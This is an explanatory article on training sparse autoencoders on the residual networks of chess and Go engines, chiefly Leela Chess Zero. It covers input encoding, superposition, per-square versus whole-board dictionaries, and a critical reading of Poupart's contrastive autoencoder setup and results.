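# Sparse autoencoders on the residual networks of chess and Go engines

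## Chess and Go engine networks, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the numbers the larger network computes between its input and its output. The autoencoder rewrites these activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called the dictionary, which it learns during training. Researchers hope that a person can work out what a single feature stands for, which is rarely possible with the raw activations. Most of this work concerns language models, but a few researchers have tried it on the networks inside chess engines, mainly Leela Chess Zero. Chess has exact rules, and the engine plays far better than the researchers studying it.

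### The engines

These networks descend from AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind started from a network with random weights, supplied the rules but no human games, and let the program play itself. Training for chess took 44 million games and about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and lost none. The same algorithm also worked for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a new network for each game.

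Leela Zero is an open-source Go program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto that closely follows AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor. The project estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's weights would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, so volunteers spread the work over their own machines.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short, is a chess engine that Gary Linscott adapted from Leela Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. It is still among the strongest engines in the world. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer design based on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, added more than 100 points on the Elo scale of playing strength and led to tournament victories over Stockfish.

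KataGo is a Go engine trained by self-play. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation. KataGo has some hand-made inputs that AlphaZero lacks, but the body of its network is of the same type.

### One position through a Leela network

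Leela Chess Zero's older networks are convolutional, like AlphaZero's, and dictionary learning on Leela began with them. The project has published a layer-by-layer description of these networks, which is now in its *Outdated documents*.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes how the program first turns a chess position into 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers. Thirteen planes describe the current board. Six mark where the mover's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king stand, six do the same for the opponent, and one records whether the position has occurred before. The previous seven boards also get thirteen planes each, bringing the total to 104. The last eight planes hold game data such as castling rights, the colour of the player to move and the count towards the fifty-move rule, and each has the same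 number on all 64 squares.

The board is always encoded from the perspective of the player to move, so the piece planes separate that player's pieces from the opponent's rather than white from black. When Black is to move, the program reverses the ranks. The black knight on f6 becomes a 1 on f3 in the plane for the mover's knights, and the white king on g1 becomes a 1 on g8 in the plane for the opponent's king.

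The first convolution converts the 112 planes into a fixed number of channels, such as 256. A convolution computes each new number on a square from the 3×3 patch around that square, using the same weights everywhere on the board (weight sharing). The residual tower that follows is a stack of blocks with the same structure. Typical sizes are 10 blocks with 128 channels, 20 with 256, or 24 with 320. Each block applies two more 3×3 convolutions and a "squeeze-and-excitation" step, adds its own input back to the result (the skip connection), and sets negative numbers to zero (ReLU). Because of the skip connection, each block modifies what earlier blocks computed rather than replacing it. With 256 channels, each square has 256 numbers after each block, one per channel. This list is the square vector, and every layer has 64 of them.

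Convolutions carry information across the board slowly. After the first one, a square's vector depends only on that square and its neighbours. Each block extends the reach by two squares, so through convolutions alone, a bishop on a1 can affect the vector at h8 only from the third block on. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that chess fits such a network less naturally than Go does, because queens can cross the board in one move and pawns move in only one direction. Monroe and Chalmers make the same criticism in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), where they argue for transformers.

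The squeeze-and-excitation step is a crude shortcut for moving information across the board. It averages each channel over all 64 squares, passes the 256 averages through a narrow layer of about 32 units, and expands the result into 256 scaling factors between 0 and 1 and 256 offsets. It then multiplies each channel by its factor and adds its offset, identically on all squares. If the queens are off the board, for example, this step can change the activations on every square at once, but the averaging loses which square the information came from.

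Three output heads take the tower's final output as input. The policy head gives a score to each of 1,858 moves. These are the 1,456 queen moves and 336 knight moves possible on an empty board, counted over all starting squares, plus 66 entries for promotions to a queen, rook or bishop. A plain pawn move to the last rank means promotion to a knight. The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The second head outputs the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and the third estimates how many moves remain in the game.

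Monroe and Chalmers give an example of such outputs from one of their transformers, whose move and result probabilities have the same form. In a bad position against Stockfish, Leela had only one move that held the draw, Kg7. The network gave that move a probability of 92.8% and estimated the chances at 2.2% win, 76.3% draw and 21.5% loss. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated the position at +7, an overwhelming advantage, but the game was drawn. The network evidently encodes a good deal of chess judgement, even without search.

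In actual play Leela does search, and Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains how. The program grows a tree of positions from the one on the board. At each branching it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of earlier visits to it, N_total is the number of visits to the position before it, and c is a constant. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move. The simplest evaluation of a position is the win probability minus the loss probability (−0.19 in the Kg7 example). The second term favours moves with a high policy probability but shrinks as a move gets more visits, and the choice then depends mainly on Q. When the program reaches a new position, it runs the network once, stores the policy there and passes the evaluation back up the tree. Once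 the search ends, it plays the move with the most visits. During training, the policy's target is the visit counts and the evaluation's target is the game's result, so some of what the search discovers ends up in the weights. The dictionaries learn only from the network's activations, so they don't capture what search adds when Leela plays. A basic autoencoder receives the activations for one position at a time, while Poupart's contrastive version receives the activations for a starting position joined to those for a later position in a line of play.

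### Why the raw numbers are hard to read

A dictionary would be unnecessary if each of the 256 channels stood for one thing, such as "a bishop attacks this square", but units in neural networks often respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

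One possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations, a particular mixture of many units. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that a space of 256 dimensions has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another. If there are more features than that, their directions overlap, and an active feature affects the readings of others. A network can tolerate this interference if few features are active at once.

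A toy network with two channels shows why. It has three features, A, B and C, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. We read off each feature by projecting the activations onto its direction. If only A is active, with strength 2, the readings are 2 for A and −1 for each of the others, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers A exactly. If A and B are both active with strength 2, the readings are 1, 1 and −2, so the right features appear at half their strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel and every reading is zero.

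Superposition remains a hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, still introduces the consequences of superposition with an "if". Superposition seems a reasonable guess for chess, since a strong player knows a great many patterns and only a few apply to any one square.

### The sparse autoencoder

The autoencoder has to find the directions without being told how many there are or what they mean. In its basic form it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

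f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D f + b′

The input h is a vector of activations, here a square vector. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix E, adds a bias b and sets negative values to zero. Each entry of the result f is the strength of one feature on this input, and most entries should be zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of D, by its strength, then adds up the results and a second bias b′ to give the reconstruction ĥ. There are more features than channels, often many times more. As Bricken and colleagues stress, recovering a long list of strengths from a short vector would ordinarily be impossible. It is feasible here only because nearly all the strengths are zero.

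Ideally, training would minimise the reconstruction error plus a charge for every active feature. A count moves in whole steps, though, and gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the strengths:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … )

A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing its output by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

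The penalty also makes the feature strengths too small. Take an input that contains feature A alone with strength 2. If the autoencoder assigns it strength a, the loss is (2 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, this gives 1.8, which is too low even though the autoencoder has identified the feature perfectly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this shrinkage with TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and training minimises the reconstruction error alone. On language models, TopK reconstructed the activations better than the L1 version at the same level of sparsity. Poupart's dictionaries for Leela use an L1 penalty, while Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) use TopK in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

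Two numbers describe how well a dictionary fits. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. R², or explained variance, is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of a baseline that always outputs the average activation vector, so 1 means a perfect reconstruction. To illustrate with the fan again, we use the three true directions for both the encoder and decoder, with no biases, and feed in four inputs.

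| Features in the input, each at strength 2 | Strengths from the encoder (A, B, C) | Active features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |

Five activations over four inputs give an L0 of 1.25. The squared errors add up to 1, compared with 15 for the baseline, so R² is 1 − 1/15, or about 0.93. Under TopK with k = 1, the encoder would have to drop either A or B from the last input. L0 would fall to 1, the squared error would rise to 3, and R² would fall to 0.80. Real dictionaries involve the same tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy on a larger scale. Poupart's has 2,048 features for activations of 256 numbers, with an L0 of about 73 and an R² of 0.81, so its reconstruction misses roughly a fifth of the variation in the activations.

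A dictionary can score well on both measures without its features being meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could score perfectly with one active feature per input by storing a direction for every possible vector, but we would learn nothing from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* also explains that if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can separate them without further assumptions. For example, a dictionary trained only on positions from one opening might merge a pawn structure and a bishop placement that are unrelated in other positions.

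The loss also contains nothing about chess moves. It rewards reconstructing the activations, regardless of how later layers use them. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage because training ignores a feature's effect on the network's output, so that effect can serve as an independent check on what the feature seems to mean.

### Probes, which need labels

The linear probe, an older way to look for concepts in a network, starts with a concept the researcher chooses, such as "the opponent's queen is under attack". The researcher labels a set of positions yes or no and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict the labels. If the probe does well on new positions, the network contains the information in a simple form. Poupart cites a 2022 study in which McGrath and colleagues used probes to find attacks and material advantage in AlphaZero.

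A program can compute the labels for concepts like these, but vaguer concepts are harder to label. *Sente*, a Go term for holding the initiative, has no agreed formula, and *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used 10,000 annotated games to probe a Go-playing network for similar concepts.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, only activations from a large number of positions. It can therefore find features that match no existing concept, which Lin and colleagues give as a reason for preferring dictionaries to probes in a network that may reason differently from people. Someone still has to label each feature by looking at the positions where it is strongest and guessing what they have in common. That guess needs a separate test, whereas a probe comes with an accuracy score for a concept fixed in advance.

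Very few studies have applied sparse autoencoders to chess and Go engines so far. The main ones are Poupart's work on Leela's residual networks and Lin and colleagues' work on one of Leela's transformers. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) also trained sparse autoencoders on chess and Othello models, but those models learn from written sequences of moves and are not engines.

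## How weight sharing repeats features across the board

Before training a sparse autoencoder on a chess engine, a researcher has to decide what counts as one training example. For language models, it is usually the activations at one word or word fragment. In a Leela network with 256 channels, a layer's activations form an 8×8×256 block of numbers. The two obvious choices are to treat the block as 64 examples of 256 numbers, one for each square, or as a single example of 16,384 numbers, with the vectors for all the squares joined end to end.

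In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used both whole-board and square vectors from the same network. Their probes took all 16,384 numbers for the board, since a concept such as material advantage has one value for the whole position. This was practical because a probe needs only one weight per number. To look for concepts without labels, they used square vectors and non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method related to dictionary learning. It approximates every square vector as a sum of directions from a common list, with no negative strengths. Their list had 36 directions per block, far fewer than the 256 channels.

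Poupart's dictionaries for Leela also work on square vectors, which Poupart calls "latent pixels". The same choice comes up in pavanyellow's *Alpha Zero SAE*, a small project that trains an AlphaZero network to play Othello and applies sparse autoencoders to it.

### One detector, 64 squares

The case for square vectors rests on weight sharing. Leaving out the skip connection, a convolution computes the vector at a square s as

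y(s) = ReLU(W₁ x(s₁) + W₂ x(s₂) + … + W₉ x(s₉) + b)

Here s₁ to s₉ are the square s and its eight neighbours, and x(s₁) to x(s₉) are the vectors on those squares in the previous layer. The matrices W₁ to W₉ and the bias b are the same for every s. If we move a group of pieces three files to the left, the nine input vectors move with them, and the same result appears three files to the left. The next layer repeats this with its own weights, so the whole pattern of activations moves with the pieces, as long as nothing comes near the edge of the board.

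For example, a knight on f3 attacks e5. If some combination of channels at e5 encodes the attack, then a knight on c3 produces the same combination at b5, provided the surroundings match. The two attacks therefore have the same direction when each square has its own vector. Joining all the squares into one vector puts the attacks in different coordinates, so they no longer share a direction.

Suppose a board has three squares and two channels, and the network marks an attacked square with the direction (0.6, 0.8) at strength 2.

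| Attacked square | Joined vector | Strengths of one per-square feature |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2, 1.6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Third | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.2, 1.6 | 0, 0, 2 |

The three joined vectors are at right angles to one another, so a whole-board dictionary needs three features to reconstruct them properly. A single direction halfway between them would reconstruct an attack on one square as an attack a third as strong on each of the three squares. On a real board, the dictionary needs up to 64 features for each concept. It needs fewer for concepts that can't occur everywhere, such as those about pawns, which never stand on the first or last rank.

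The per-square dictionary needs one feature, and its strengths in the right-hand column also show where the attack is. On a chess board these strengths form an 8×8 heat map. McGrath and colleagues drew such maps for their directions. In the third block, one direction measured how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark the player's own possible moves, and better moves, such as capturing an undefended queen on d2, were darker.

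*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* studies language models whose activations don't divide into squares, and it looks for features such as "there is a knight on f3" separately for each square. Piece placement alone gives 736 such facts, counting 64 squares for each of the ten kinds of non-pawn piece (five per colour) and 48 for each colour of pawn. A per-square dictionary could cover all of them with 12 features.

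### The cost of the copies

An autoencoder has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for each pair of a feature and an input number. The table uses Poupart's dictionary size, with a copy of each feature on every chess square or every point of a 19×19 Go board. It omits the biases, which are few by comparison.

| | Square vectors | Whole chess board | Whole Go board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one example | 256 | 16,384 | 92,416 |
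| Features | 2,048 | 131,072 | 739,328 |
| Weights | 1.05 million | 4.3 billion | 137 billion |

In a whole-board dictionary for chess, each example and the list of features are both 64 times longer than in a per-square dictionary, so the number of weights grows by a factor of 64², or 4,096. For Go the factor is 361², about 130,000. At four bytes per weight, the chess dictionary would take up 17 gigabytes, far more than the Leela network it is meant to explain. Computation grows less, by a factor of about 64, because the per-square dictionary has to run 64 times for each position. In an ideal whole-board dictionary, 63 of every 64 weights would be zero, because each copy of a feature concerns one square, but training would have to produce those zeros from the data.

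Each copy also gets only a share of the data. Suppose a threat occurs in one position out of twenty, on a single square each time. In 200,000 positions, a per-square feature gets 10,000 examples of it, while the 64 copies get about 156 each on average and far fewer on unusual squares. Some copies would probably end up as dead features, and the concept would then seem to exist on only part of the board.

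Per-square and whole-board dictionaries are hard to compare by L0 and R². Poupart's per-square dictionary has about 73 active features per square, or almost 4,700 per position, so a whole-board dictionary with the same content would have an L0 of almost 4,700. R² also differs because the baseline for square vectors is one average vector for the entire board, while the baseline for joined vectors contains a separate average for each square and is therefore harder to beat. If the activations have a total variation of 10, of which 2 comes from differences between the squares' averages, a reconstruction error of 2 gives an R² of 0.80 with the first baseline and 0.75 with the second.

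These disadvantages follow from arithmetic. No published study seems to have trained both kinds of dictionary on the same chess engine, so nobody has measured how much worse the whole-board version would be in practice.

### What square vectors leave out

Treating each square as a separate example produces a lot of data, but the examples are far from independent. McGrath and colleagues got 640,000 square vectors from 10,000 positions. After the first block, each vector depends on a 7×7 patch, and, ignoring the board's edges, the patches of two neighbouring squares share 42 of their 49 squares. If one square of a position is in the training data and its neighbour is in the test data, the test is too easy. The training and test data should therefore come from different positions, or better, from different games.

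At least half of the examples are also empty squares, since there are never more than 32 pieces. A dictionary that minimises the average error may use many of its features to represent them. One option is to sample the squares unevenly. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, sampled ten points per picture from an image-recognition network, with larger activations more likely to be chosen. The same sampling would be easy to apply to chess, though an empty square can matter a lot, for instance as a king's only flight square.

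Many chess concepts involve several squares. If a bishop on g5 pins a knight on f6 to a queen on d8, the network may represent part of the pin at each of the three squares. A per-square dictionary might then have one feature for a pinned piece and another for a pinning piece, and someone would have to notice that both describe the same pin. A whole-board dictionary could in principle have a single feature for this pin, though it would need others for the same kind of pin on other squares.

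Facts about the whole position are even harder to capture. If the network copies such a fact to every square, a per-square feature can capture it and will be active on all 64. But the network can also spread the fact across squares so that no single vector contains it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero, found that the network stored information about passing along the top edge of the board. Manipulating this information doubled the probability the network gave to a pass. Information about who was winning appeared as checkerboard patterns.

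A per-square reading can't recover information encoded in a checkerboard pattern. For example, a channel could have the value 3 on light squares and 1 on dark squares when the player to move is winning, and the reverse when that player is losing. We can't tell from a 3 who is winning unless we also know the colour of the square. A whole-board dictionary could capture the pattern with one direction.

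Heat maps also rely on the assumption that the vector at e4 is about e4, which McGrath and colleagues call a strong assumption. The skip connection favours it by adding each number to the one at the same square and channel a block later, but nothing in the network enforces it. They checked some cases by correlating individual activations with the placement of pieces in 1.4 million grandmaster positions. One channel at e4 correlated with opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. Another correlated first with the opponent's light-squared bishop in the centre, in later layers with an opposing pawn on e4, and finally with a knight on c3, which attacks e4. Both channels stayed connected to e4, although the content of the second changed. The researchers could not explain most of their directions in the later layers, and they mention as one possible reason that activations there may no longer correspond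 to their squares.

### Edges and exact squares

A pattern can shift without changing a filter's response only away from the edges of the board. In a 3×3 patch centered on a1, five of the nine squares are off the board, and the program fills them with zeros (zero padding). If one of the input planes has a 1 on every square, a filter that adds up the patch gets 9 in the middle, 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner. Modern Descartes' *How to Detect Edges using ConvNets* explains this technique for Go boards. *ChessLC0 / encoding_simple.py*, third-party code for a Leela-style input, has such a plane as the last of its 112. Even without one, the biases can make the activations on the board nonzero after the first convolution, and the second convolution can then distinguish them from the padding.

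The edge signal travels inward by one square per convolution. After the first convolution, it needs four residual blocks to cross all eight files of a chessboard and nine to cross all 19 lines of a Go board. A square can be identified without a signal from the far side, and the signal from the nearest edge can reach every square by the second block in chess and the fifth in Go. Most layers of a typical tower could therefore contain the exact location of every square.

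McGrath and colleagues found a sign of this gradual spread in AlphaZero, whose blocks lack the squeeze-and-excitation step. One of their directions in the first block marked only diagonal moves of up to three squares, which is as far as one convolution and one block can reach. In Leela, squeeze-and-excitation combines information from the whole board much sooner, but it treats all squares alike, so it doesn't by itself show where a square is.

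Image networks pick up position from padding. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of two trained image-recognition networks. They then trained one small convolution on the networks' activations to produce a map that rises steadily from left to right, whatever the picture shows. On photographs, the rank correlation with the correct map was 0.93 for a residual network, 0.74 for an older network without skip connections, and 0.01 when the convolution received the photographs directly. The residual network still reached 0.99 on a completely black picture, which contains no clue to position, so the padding must be the source. A follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), *Position, Padding and Predictions*, reports that networks without padding don't encode position at all.

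Information about absolute location is more useful to a chess network than to an image network. Silver and colleagues point out that pawns can advance two squares only from the second rank and promote only on the eighth, and that castling differs between kingside and queenside. The rules of Go are the same at every point except at the edges.

The evidence from Leela is more limited. Poupart showed one feature that is active mostly on a1, and measured how evenly the features' activity spreads over the board, finding an entropy of 2.25. Assuming natural logarithms, that corresponds to an even spread over nine or ten squares, while a feature equally active on all 64 squares would score 4.16.

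This can't all be due to padding. Pieces tend to stand on certain squares, so a feature for a castled king would concentrate on a few squares even if weight sharing were perfect. A better test would repeat the experiment of Islam, Jia and Bruce on Leela by trying to predict the square from its vector, preferably using empty squares with similar surroundings. If the square is easy to predict, one concept may have slightly different directions at the edge and in the centre, and a per-square dictionary may learn it two or three times, which is still far fewer than 64.

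### Repairing either kind of dictionary

The simplest way to discourage features for single squares is to subtract each square's average activation vector before training the autoencoder. This takes only 16,384 extra numbers. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) describes a Go network with a similar correction, a separate learned bias for each point on the board. Subtraction removes only what is constant on a square, so it won't help where the square changes how the network represents a concept.

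Pooling turns a per-square dictionary into a description of the whole position. For each feature, we take the maximum or the average of its 64 strengths, which gives 2,048 numbers per position. An attack of strength 2 on a single square has a maximum of 2 but an average of 0.03. The maximum is therefore better for detecting whether a feature occurs anywhere, and the average for measuring how much of it there is. Both discard the location. Averaging the activations before training the dictionary is riskier. In the checkerboard example, the average is 2 whether the player is winning or losing.

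We can find and merge the copies in a whole-board dictionary after training. Gorton compares features under rotations and reflections by trying every transformation and keeping the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. For chess we would try shifts instead. There are 225 shifts if each feature can move up to seven squares either way along both axes, which means nearly two trillion comparisons for 131,072 features. If each copy is concentrated on one square, we can compare just its 256 numbers for that square. However, merging doesn't reduce the compute needed for training, and it can't restore copies that the dictionary never learned.

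Building the shifts into the dictionary is more efficient. In a convolutional dictionary, each feature is a small patch of activations that can appear anywhere on the board. *Group Invariant Dictionary Learning* (Soh, 2020) gives a general method for learning dictionaries that respect a symmetry, and shifts by whole steps lead to the convolutional kind. A per-square dictionary is the smallest version, with one-square patches. With 3×3 patches, Poupart's 2,048 features would need about 9.4 million weights, still a tiny fraction of 4.3 billion, and one feature could cover a king and the pawns in front of it.

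Larger patches have other problems. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) reports that convolutional autoencoders tended to learn useless features that copy single points of the input, even with standard countermeasures. It addressed this with a stricter form of sparsity that keeps each feature active only at its strongest location in an image. That rule would suit chess badly, because a position can easily contain two undefended pieces, and a feature for undefended pieces should mark both.

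*Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Erdogan and Lucic, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much duplicate features hurt a dictionary, though it uses rotated and reflected images instead of shifted chess positions. An ordinary dictionary needs a different direction for each orientation of the same shape. The paper's autoencoder learns to give all orientations the same feature strengths and to reconstruct the activations for one standard orientation. A separately trained matrix then converts these into the activations for the actual orientation. One matrix covers a quarter turn, and applying it twice covers a half turn, so the number of weights doesn't grow with the number of orientations.

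They compared the equivariant dictionaries with ordinary ones of the same size and with ordinary ones that had four times as many features, enough for a copy of each feature in four orientations. Probes that used the equivariant dictionaries were the most accurate on images of simple shapes, galaxies and blood cells. This suggests that a dictionary can have room for the copies without learning them well. The ordinary dictionaries still had the lowest reconstruction error on the galaxies and blood cells. If this carries over to chess, a whole-board dictionary could have a good R² and still be the less useful one.

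The method needs transformations that return to the start after a fixed number of steps, as four quarter turns do. It doesn't transfer directly to shifts on a chess board, because repeated shifts push pieces off the edge. It fits reflections better, and these matter even for a per-square dictionary, because weight sharing repeats a pattern across squares without changing the way it points. The diagonal moves that McGrath and colleagues found in the first block all went towards the upper right, so moves to the upper left presumably need a separate direction in activation space.

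Gorton's group crosscoder also connects such pairs. It is a sparse autoencoder that takes the activations for the original picture and reconstructs them along with those for every rotated or reflected version. In the image network, its features fell into clearer families than those of an ordinary dictionary. It also showed that a line feature looks the same after half a turn, while a curve feature needs a full turn.

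For chess, we could run Leela on a position and its left-right mirror image, then give the autoencoder the vector at c4 in the original and have it reconstruct both that vector and the one at f4 in the mirror image. With 2,048 features, this takes about 1.6 million weights. The comparison is fair only once neither side can castle. Flipping the board top to bottom doesn't work the same way, because pawns move in only one direction.

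## Training a dictionary on Leela's residual networks

To train a dictionary on Leela, a researcher collects positions, saves the network's activations on them, trains autoencoders with different penalties and chooses one. Poupart describes most of this in an appendix, and the released data and code clarify some details.

### Collecting the positions

The positions come from about 20,000 games of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running tournament for chess programs. Poupart gives the total as 20 million positions, but that would be 1,000 per game, or 500 moves by each side, which is far longer than a typical game. Hugging Face lists the released dataset, *lczero-planning/boards*, as having 1 to 10 million rows, so the real total is probably a few million. The difference hardly matters for the training, which used only a small sample of the positions.

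Poupart kept only positions after the "book exit" and after at least 20 plies, or ten moves by each side. The book is the set of opening moves that the organisers choose in advance, so the engines pick their own moves only once it ends. Without this filter, the sample would contain many copies of the same early positions. But the filter also gives the dictionary fewer examples of undeveloped pieces and uncastled kings.

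Poupart randomly drew 200,000 of the remaining positions for training and 20,000 for testing. Long games contribute more positions, which biases the sample towards endgames. The sample averages about ten training positions and one test position per game. Poupart doesn't mention splitting the data by game, so most test positions probably come from games that also supplied training positions.

Each position has 64 squares, so the training sample gives 12.8 million square vectors for each board in the comparison. Lin and colleagues used about 800 million vectors for their transformer.

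Since Leela's input includes the seven previous boards, each row of the table released on Hugging Face contains an earlier position and the seven moves played from it. The first row starts with the black king on f6 and a white knight on e5. Seven moves later, the king is on d5 and the knight is on c4. The network evaluates this last position, with the other seven boards as its history.

Poupart also built an online demo, with code on Hugging Face. When a position comes without any history, the demo repeats the current board in place of the earlier ones. Real games don't produce such a history, so a feature could behave somewhat differently in the demo than in training.

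### Two positions in one vector

Poupart used four checkpoints of a ten-layer Leela network, saved at different stages of training. Their names include their Elo ratings: 1893, 3051, 4012 and 4238. The top two ratings are more than 1,000 points above any human player's and presumably come from matches between Leela's own networks. The ratings are useful mainly for ranking the checkpoints.

The paper is unclear about the size of the autoencoder's input. Poupart gives the activations a dimension of 256, but the contrastive autoencoder takes two vectors joined end to end, one from the root position and one from a later position. If each had 256 numbers, the input would have 512.

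The activation data released on Hugging Face has only 128 channels for each position. The demo's code takes the 128 numbers for a square in the root position and appends the 128 for the same square in the later position. The 256 numbers are therefore two square vectors, and the network is one of Leela's smaller ones, with ten blocks of 128 channels.

The paper also doesn't specify which layer the main dictionary was trained on. The demo's settings on Hugging Face list the strongest checkpoint, 4238, and layer 9, which is the last of the ten if the count starts at zero. The input size of 256 and the 2,048 features match the paper. However, the configuration is named "debug", so it may not be the exact dictionary behind the paper's results.

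Each feature's direction has one half for the root position and another for the later position. A feature can represent something present in both positions or in only one.

### Closing a loophole in the penalty

Under the basic L1 penalty, as explained earlier, an autoencoder can lower its charge by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* calls some constraint on these lengths one of the most common additions to the method. Poupart leaves the lengths free and changes the penalty instead:

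loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (f₁‖D₁‖ + f₂‖D₂‖ + … )

D₁, the first column of the decoder matrix, is the first feature's direction, and ‖D₁‖ is its length. The feature adds a vector of length f₁‖D₁‖ to the reconstruction. The table shows three pairs of values for f₁ and ‖D₁‖ that produce the same contribution, of length 2.

| Strength | Length of direction | Basic penalty (before λ) | Corrected penalty (before λ) |
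|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |

Under the basic penalty, training favours the last row, and the penalty approaches zero as the directions get longer. It then barely pushes the autoencoder to switch features off. Poupart points out that many features can stay active while the sum of their strengths is small, so the L1 penalty is low but L0 doesn't fall. The corrected penalty is the same in all three rows and falls only if the feature contributes less.

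The correction has the same best solution as Cunningham and colleagues' method of fixing the lengths at one, since we can rescale any feature to length one without changing the reconstruction or the corrected penalty. It does not fix the shrinkage problem, and it makes raw strengths hard to compare between features. A strength of 0.2 on a direction of length 10 has the same effect as a strength of 2 on a direction of length 1, so a ranking of the strongest features on a square should use strength multiplied by length.

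Poupart's formula for the contrastive loss, an extra term that compares two continuations, still uses unscaled strengths. Lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths to match can therefore reduce this term without changing the reconstruction.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Because the penalty weight λ has no predetermined correct value, Poupart trained autoencoders with a range of values and plotted R² against L0.

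At one end of such a curve, λ = 0 and the loss does not penalize feature activity. The released activations contain no negative numbers, so the dictionary could copy them exactly with 256 of its 2,048 features, one for each number. At the other end, λ is very large, every feature stays off, and the decoder can output only its bias, so R² is zero at best.

Between these ends, Poupart found a power-law relation between R² and L0. It can hold only over part of the range, because R² can't exceed 1. Poupart chose settings that balance the two measures but doesn't give the final λ or a rule for the balance. Another researcher could reasonably have chosen a different point on the curve, so the resulting L0 and R² depend on that choice as much as on the network.

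Poupart also set the optimiser's β₁ parameter to 0, so that no momentum carried over from earlier steps. This made training more stable.

According to Poupart's project page, reviewers for a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, found the descriptions of the choice of settings, the data generation and the choice of layers too thin for others to reproduce the method fully. The released files contain some of the missing details, but they came with almost no documentation.

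### The final dictionary

The figures given earlier for Poupart's dictionary (2,048 features, an L0 of 73 and an R² of 0.81) are for the contrastive version, so the 73 active features describe one square in two positions.

About 3.6% of the dictionary is active on a given input, and the reconstruction loses 19% of the variance. The squared error is 21.8, summed over 256 numbers, so a typical number is off by about 0.29. An R² of 0.81 implies that a typical number differs from its own average by about 0.67, so the typical error is a little over 40% of the typical deviation.

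The dictionary may also reconstruct one position better than the other, which the overall R² would not show. If both halves of the vector vary equally, an R² of 0.90 for the root position and 0.72 for the later one would average 0.81. Such a gap is plausible because the contrastive training includes an extra reconstruction loss for only the root position. Poupart reports only the combined figure, although the later position contains the information about where a line of play leads.

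Poupart describes going from 256 dimensions to 73 active features as a reduction of around 71%, but dimensions and features aren't directly comparable. The 256 dimensions are the same for every input, whereas the 73 features are a different selection from 2,048 each time. To rebuild the vector, we need to know which features are active as well as how strong they are. Identifying one of 2,048 features takes 11 bits, so identifying 73 adds about 800 bits, as much as 25 numbers of 32 bits each.

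The baseline of 256 is also too high for comparing sparsity, because many of the activations in the released data are exactly zero. It would be fairer to compare the 73 active features with the average number of nonzero activations, which Poupart doesn't report.

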